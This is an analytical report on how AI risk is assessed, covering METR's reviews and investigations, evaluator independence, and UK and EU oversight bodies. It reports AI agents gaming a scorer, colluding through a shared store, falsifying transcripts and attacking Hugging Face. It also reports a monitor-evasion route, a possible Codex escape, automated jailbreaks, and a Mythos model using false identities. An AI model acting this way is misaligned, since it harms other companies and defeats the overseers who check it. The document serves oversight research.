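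In October METR again questioned the methods of an Anthropic Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. Its reviews have therefore tested Anthropic's reasoning more than they have changed its ratings. A regulator can use such a review to demand better evidence, but a deployer learns much less from it, because criticizing the argument for "very low" doesn't provide an alternative probability.

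The reviews also depended on Anthropic choosing to share its drafts and confidential material. The rule for models that automate research did not require an outside review of either the February or the August report, because Anthropic did not consider that threshold crossed.

### A separate team inside the developer

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a stricter division of labour. She imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control (AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work). One team would only estimate risk. Safety researchers and project leaders would manage the risk, and a board of technical experts would make the most important decisions.

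The project would stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training, before employees start using a model, and before a model gets access to more systems. At each one, the monitoring team would estimate the probability of every major bad outcome if the project continued to the next checkpoint, along with the total risk of catastrophe. The technical teams would separately have to argue that going ahead was safe, and the board could approve only by a supermajority. Separate auditors would check whether everyone followed the rules.

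The board would hear from the people who want to proceed and from people who have no model to defend. Both groups' estimates would come closer to a proper risk estimate than Anthropic's ratings do, because they would give a number for the risk of a defined step. In an emergency, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee halt a training run without waiting for an estimate, and would require senior approval only to extend the halt.

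She knows that the Red Book's committee feared separate groups would communicate less well, and she suggests weekly meetings between the teams to address this. She thinks the stakes and the pressure of international rivalry justify separation anyway. She offers no evidence that a separate team would estimate more accurately.

Her plan also depends on an unusual board. Congress would give it legal authority, and she suggests that the president nominate experts and the Senate confirm them, much as they do for US nuclear safety boards. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others as far as possible. A company's board also has to consider sales and the share price. If the monitoring team reports a 3% risk of disaster and the product team reports that a delay would cost $10 billion, the same directors weigh both figures, and they control the monitoring team's budget and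 the career of its head. The team can learn that the directors prefer lower estimates even if nobody orders it to produce one.

Separating the team that estimates risk from the team that builds the product can help even when both answer to the same board. It protects the estimators from the managers whose product is at stake, and it creates a record of what the estimators believed before the decision. It does little against pressure from the board itself, unless someone outside the board appoints the estimators or sees their estimate at the same time as the board.

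Anthropic's existing trust could appoint and dismiss the head of a monitoring team, and the team could publish its probabilities on the day the board receives them, leaving out details that would help attackers. In the third step of Anthropic's procedure, the chief executive would still decide on release but would no longer approve the estimate. This change would not slow down an emergency response. The team would still be estimating the risk of one company's models, using that company's definitions, so a bank choosing between Claude and a competitor's model could not use its estimates to compare the two.

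## METR and other outside evaluators of AI developers

An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests an AI developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Unlike the developer's own staff, it can examine competing companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, and also received private information on how the companies used them.

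Developers decide what evaluators may see and usually which question they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards, or to add evidence about them. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes much the same purpose. An evaluator might therefore test a company's claim that its monitoring system catches misbehaving AI agents, but such a test cannot by itself show how much risk those agents pose.

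### Who pays the evaluators

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. The donors it names include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can raise a lot of money without charging developers.

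METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which include its own risk reports, its reviews of developers' reports and its tests of leading models. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. It seems to have been less strict about donations before. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

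METR accepts free use of developers' models, which is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens are a weaker inducement than a fee because METR cannot pay salaries with them. But a large investigation can need a great many tokens, so a developer can slow it down by supplying fewer.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models could secretly work against their developers, takes a different view of fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment, as assessors do in older industries. Evidence from those industries is mixed. S&P's bond ratings rose after it began to charge issuers, but pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when a central pool paid them and the factories could not choose them. A fee therefore does not have to corrupt an assessor,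 but much depends on who sets it and who picks the assessor.

Evaluators also have to convince developers that they can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers who work on an unreleased model know which company made it, and they discuss it under a codename. This protects the developer, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from questioning the work before it is finished.

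### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is the most detailed public account of an outside investigation.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but the agents shared a store of software packages and discovered they could leave messages in it. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

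Within hours these agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They believed, wrongly as far as METR could tell, that the automatic scorer would read their records and reject any flag they had not obtained by exploiting the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

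OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for what was planned as a single two-day visit at the end of July. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and of its written reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected more simply, by whether they contained the address of the message board.

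The estimated probability of an attack depends heavily on which agents are sampled. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board, or 58%, joined the attack. METR gives the number of agents in the whole test only as "tens of thousands". If it was 30,000, about 2% attacked. In a sample chosen for signs of intrusion, the share would be close to 100%. An evaluator who has only this last sample can describe how agents attack but not how often.

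METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An estimating body could use the same check whenever a developer controls the records. The weakness of METR's check is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

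On 28 July, a day before the first visit, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation of this kind requires, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. It got some of this access at OpenAI:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
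| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches through the training data | The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour |

METR's lack of access to the internal model was the most damaging gap. With access, METR could have recreated the situation many times and counted how often the agents attacked. OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution after the model had taken part in a break-in, but it left outsiders with only one incident to study.

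METR also did not claim to have assessed whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach had spread, or how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were, all of which were outside the scope. A regulator deciding whether to restrict OpenAI would want to know these things.

Even within the scope of its evaluation, METR could not fully trust the records. The agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the fakes were small and obvious experiments. METR found no agent that had deleted a message, but it could not rule out that one had. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights by 19 July on a system that ran the package store, before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July.

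The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. OpenAI raised the limit on their use of the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million, and METR estimates that it received about $400,000 worth of use for free. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on Sol. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the agent that analysed the episode failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

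### Who sees the findings first and who can change them

METR's agreement with OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI had not cut anything important to the conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

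OpenAI used the investigation in writing its own report on the attack. METR did not see that report before it came out.

METR knew that a damaging report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after the next serious incident, and it acknowledged in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its main claims and conclusions. METR's acknowledgment is direct evidence that concern about future access can influence what an evaluator writes, though nobody has shown that METR dropped or reversed a finding.

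A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and thought the law might have to force companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, as it does for the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An airline that disliked the NTSB's last report cannot refuse the agency entry the next time.

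OpenAI had more control over another project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and they had to use OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its security limits and act with all of its user's permissions.

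OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions. They had agreed to these terms and expected future evaluations to be more open. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

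A company running Codex in August could not guard against a weakness it didn't know about. A rise in a published risk estimate, for example from 0.1% to 0.5%, could have warned the company without describing the weakness, though it might also have alerted attackers.

Developers have reason to fear leaks. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

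METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence that criticism does not automatically end access. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR objected that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic still let METR review two sections of its August report. But METR is only one evaluator, and it is prominent enough that the press would notice if a developer dropped it. Small, little-known groups have less protection against losing access.

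### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist that evaluators complete and publish. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compared the standard's independence clauses with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine, and found the standard full of loopholes.

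Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman correctly objects that this wording leaves out competitors, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaking the clause. Section 2.4(3) does require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, so readers would at least learn of it. The problem is real. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

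Section 2.4(5) deals with employment. It asks whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Somebody who left the company last month can truthfully answer no, and so can somebody with a job offer from it. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

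- A member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his previous job.
- Luke Hewitt had been a consultant to OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion before he co-wrote an evaluation of one of its models for Transluce, another evaluator.

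The checklist question misses all three, but section 2.4 requires in general terms that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Job talks with the company under assessment are a potential conflict, so the standard covers them in principle. METR also seems to have disclosed them, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment. The fault is in the checklist, which leaves evaluators to decide for themselves whether to disclose such talks. Adding a question about the last four years and any pending offers would fix this.

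The assessment that involved the job talks also led METR's Ajeya Cotra to conclude that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted that conclusion two weeks before it sold shares to the public. The job talks evidently did not stop METR from publishing bad news, though they could have softened it. Disclosure cannot settle whether they did, but recusal can, at least in part. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which allow an expert with a relevant tie to take part in a discussion but not to vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

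Bak-Coleman also criticises how the checklist handles relatives. He imagines an evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister and then assesses that company, and he argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal this. The general clause would require disclosure if the evaluator recognised the gift as a conflict, but people are bad at recognising their own conflicts, which is why other professions specify which relatives count.

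Donors are harder to deal with because they are neither the company under evaluation nor the evaluation's staff, so the clauses on control and employment do not cover them. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. His first article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel about an oil-industry evaluator with similar ties. He also applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

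It is less clear which way these donors would push evaluators. Someone with shares in an AI developer gains if evaluators find little risk. But many of the charities fund this work because they fear an AI catastrophe, and they might stop supporting a group that found the danger to be small. An evaluator could face both pressures at once, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. Readers need to know about both, so disclosures under AEF-1 should include major donors' holdings and their stated views on AI risk.

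Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure developers can exert through control of future access. No change to the checklist would fix this. Every evaluator that hopes to return to a developer has this conflict, so disclosing it doesn't help readers distinguish an honest report from one written cautiously to keep access. The conflict would go away only if evaluators had a right of access that the developer could not withdraw, or an agreement long enough to cover several unwelcome reports.

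### What embedded evaluators were promised

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer, with continuing access to its systems and staff. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same on 12 September 2026 and spoke of "employee-like access".

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on what this should mean. More than 100 people signed it, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

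1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Leading AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact reports only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.
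4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. This includes protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after a critical report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The first condition permits fees, so both Apollo and METR could meet it. It is stricter than AEF-1's clause on control because it rules out ownership by any leading AI company, not only the one under evaluation. The fourth condition responds to the problem of future access, but the protections it specifies concern lawsuits and money. A developer that declined to renew an agreement would do neither legal nor financial harm, and an evaluator would find it hard to prove that a critical report was the reason. The letter describes AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and says that far more work is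 necessary.

None of the five conditions protects employees who talk to evaluators.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

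Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was his job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believes the real reason was his repeated warning that companies are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

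OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October (in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), its research leaders said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

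Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three did, and Korbak says it did not tell him either. Both accounts give OpenAI's remaining employees a reason to be cautious. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose their job for speaking frankly with an evaluator. If OpenAI is right, an employee can lose their job for telling an evaluator something the company's rules prohibit, so they need to be sure what the rules allow before they speak. Evaluators who interview staff are therefore likely to hear less than before. A developer could reduce this effect by giving employees written permission to discuss everything within an evaluation's scope.

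### What OpenAI and Anthropic delivered

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the terms:

| Assessor | What it assesses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
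| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful actions | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

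Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring project. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal, which is useful information even though readers won't learn what the employee said.

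The assessors have much less access than an OpenAI employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee is unlikely to bring them a complaint about management. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

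OpenAI can also restrict access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that the four organisations are good choices and the work is worth doing, but it does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

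Goodfire is the furthest from being an independent assessor. Anthropic has invested in it, and thezvi relates that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. Refusing so much money is some evidence of independence. Still, Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which it assesses and which might one day pay billions for it. Much of what Goodfire finds will also go to OpenAI's researchers rather than the public.

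In early 2026, months before the pledge, METR spent three weeks searching Anthropic's agent monitoring for weaknesses. METR's November assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research also relied on work inside the company. Both produced important findings, but they were separate projects, each with a set subject and an end date. A fully embedded evaluator would still be at the company when the pace of research next changed.

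OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies had signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its obligation as independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor can report that the controls exist and that staff follow them without estimating the remaining risk. Because the accord is voluntary, a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can look for a more agreeable auditor, as banks once did with rating agencies.

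### A common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a single AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money. METR's $71 million somewhat weakens the argument about philanthropy, although few evaluators are as well known as METR.

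A common fund makes each evaluator less dependent on any one developer. If one developer pays for an evaluator's entire $10 million annual budget, it can close the evaluator down by ending the contract. If five developers contribute equally to a fund and one leaves in anger, the evaluator loses only $2 million a year. A law requiring all five to contribute would prevent even that loss.

The developers who pay into the fund would all rather the public thought AI was safe, so a fund they govern together could still favour lenient evaluators. As in Gujarat, the pool would need other safeguards, in this case a board with no developers on it and a rule that no developer may refuse the evaluator it is assigned.

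Funding also does not guarantee an evaluator access. METR takes no fees and has enough donors, yet it still had to accept OpenAI's terms to see the transcripts. A fund could help by making access a condition of membership, so that a developer that shut out an evaluator would lose the right to advertise itself as independently assessed.

### From an evaluation to a risk estimate

METR has come closer than any other evaluator to the evidence that a risk estimate needs, and an invented calculation shows how much would still be missing. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a week, and the harm in question is an unauthorised action by one of them that causes more than $10 million of damage to another company. The expected number of such events in a year is

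tasks × chance of a serious unauthorised action × share that monitoring misses × chance that a missed action does the damage.

With 52 million tasks in the year, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious unauthorised action per task, monitoring that misses 5% of those actions, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a missed action causes damage on that scale, the expected number of such events is 0.026, which gives about a 2.6% chance of at least one in the year. If agents learn a trick for hiding their actions and monitoring misses 20%, the chance rises to 9.9%.

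An evaluation like METR and Redwood's of OpenAI's monitoring bears on only the third factor, the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Their evaluation showed that agents could have hidden their actions, but it did not measure that share. OpenAI's records contain the number of tasks and at least the unauthorised actions that somebody noticed. The last factor depends on how well other companies defend themselves, which evaluators could not learn from any amount of access to OpenAI.

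The calculation also assumes that agents act independently, which they clearly did not in the Hugging Face attack. If agents recruit one another, unauthorised actions come in groups, so for the same average number of actions, serious incidents would be rarer than the calculation suggests but much larger. For this reason, METR's account of how the message board grew is probably more useful to a modeller than any single percentage in the report.

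A test result also depends on the conditions of the test. OpenAI notes that an agent's performance depends on the "harness", the software around the model that lets it use tools and recover from mistakes, and wants evaluation reports to specify which claim the test was meant to check. A bank that runs the same model in its own harness may face a different risk. Conditions also change over time. The monitoring review covered OpenAI's system as of 21 July and earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while the evaluators worked. A body that publishes risk estimates would need new figures every week or month, which a visit of six days or even four months cannot provide.

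As a first step, METR could add a forecast to each report, which would require no new access. After the Hugging Face investigation, it might have published the probability that more than 100 agents at any leading developer would again join in an unauthorised attack within six months. Others could have scored this forecast by February 2027. Developers would have to be required to report such attacks, because otherwise a developer could make a high estimate look wrong by not reporting one.

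## Public bodies that assess AI risk in Britain, the EU and internationally

When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, OpenAI decided which records METR saw and what it could publish. A public assessor can avoid such terms if the law gives it access and taxes fund it. Neither Britain nor the EU has fully set up such a body yet. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs skilled testers but sees unreleased models only when developers agree. The EU can order developers to give it access to their models, and has appointed a panel of outside experts to warn it when it should examine one.

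### A testing institute inside a ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Indian Express.

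The same story describes the institute's "red team", which plays the part of an attacker. Four of its members asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It passes the results to the developers, who try to close the gaps.

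Six hours of work by specialists shows that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't show how many people would try to get past it, or how many of them could make a weapon from a recipe.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which runs AISI, also promotes AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI to help the economy grow. The department promised that the renewed institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". That goal gives the institute a reason to play down what it finds. The ministry that vouched for British beef had a similar conflict, because it also had to consider farmers'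 interests.

The press release also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When Rishi Sunak founded it in 2023, he promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. An institute with about a hundred technical staff can reasonably concentrate on the gravest dangers, but ministers made the change by announcement and could drop another harm in the same way. If a body published risk estimates, ministers could easily make its total look smaller by dropping a harm, without changing any of the probabilities.

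Jade Leung, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, is both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Her two posts give the institute's testers a direct route to the Prime Minister. They also make her partly responsible for both the findings and the advice on what to do about them. There is no public evidence that this has changed a finding.

### Access that others can withdraw

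AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. A foreign government can also affect these agreements. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico had two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official. In a letter published that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the US had access to a model called Mythos 5.1.

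On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. British officials had spent weeks discussing access with the US government and the developers, at a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

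METR admitted that worry about future access affected some of its judgement calls. AISI could have the same worry. If it published a very high risk estimate for an American company's main product, the company and the US government might both object, and British ministers might then have to negotiate to restore its testers' access. Nobody has shown that AISI has softened a report for this reason.

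### From a test to a response

AISI's evaluation of the first Mythos model shows that the institute can work quickly but can do little with its findings. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because the company feared it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

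Other governments could read these findings but not check them. The European Commission still had no access to Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

AISI could not restrict the model. Anthropic decided to hold it back before AISI published its findings, so the publication cannot explain that decision, although the company may have heard some results privately before deciding.

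In a more alarming AISI test later in the year, a Mythos model tried to install malicious software without being specifically told to. It invented false identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The institute shares such findings with developers so that they can improve their safeguards. One stopped exercise cannot establish how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use, which a deployer would want to know.

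AISI's research got a more visible response late in 2026. The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete by itself doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If the doubling time falls from eight months to five, the length is multiplied by 5.3 in a year instead of 2.8.

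In a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, which the government published, the institute warned that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to control it, and that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human help might appear only after the process had begun. It also found no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough for much more powerful systems. Burnham then told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, he announced a new government committee on AI and four principles that Britain will promote when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

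Besides the letter, Burnham was concerned about a cyberattack that had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He thought the attackers might have used AI. None of the measures he announced restricted a particular model, but his government's planned cyber security law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would give forecasters more incidents to score their estimates against.

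The House of Commons committee on business and science called for a new AI regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend services. The Society for Computers & Law summarises the committee's report in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable because they answer to Parliament, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting rules. The committee also listed ten weaknesses in the present system, including the lack of defined risk thresholds and of any legal power to access models.

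This would put the estimate, the threshold and the response in three different places. But a separate regulator would not by itself protect AISI from ministers, who could still set its budget and narrow its remit. The committee also hopes that Britain will build a large export industry on its skill in testing AI. If it does, testers will have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose products they test.

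### The EU's panel of experts

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for the rules on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel to advise the office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the panel's tasks, which include helping to develop ways of testing models, advising on which models the law should treat as especially risky, and alerting the office to dangers.

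*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission appoints up to 60 experts, who serve for two years and may be reappointed. During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations. The requirement covers relatives, which Bak-Coleman found to be a gap in the evaluators' own checklist.

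The regulation has no waiting period, though, so an expert could leave a developer one day and join the panel the next. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI engaged as an assessor in November 2026. A contract of that kind belongs in a declaration of interests, but the ban does not clearly cover it, because the regulation mentions only contracts that the expert holds. A strict rule would exclude much of the relevant expertise, as it would in food safety, because the people who have tested the strongest models have mostly done so by arrangement with the developers.

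Nationality limits the choice further. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries should have at least one expert and at most three. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) blames the quotas on pressure from the member states, which had to approve the regulation. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country could supply a specialist in such a young field. He urged the Commission to use an exception that lets it leave a country out when it needs the seat for other expertise. The Commission filled all 60 seats on 1 June 2026. The members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several people who test models professionally.

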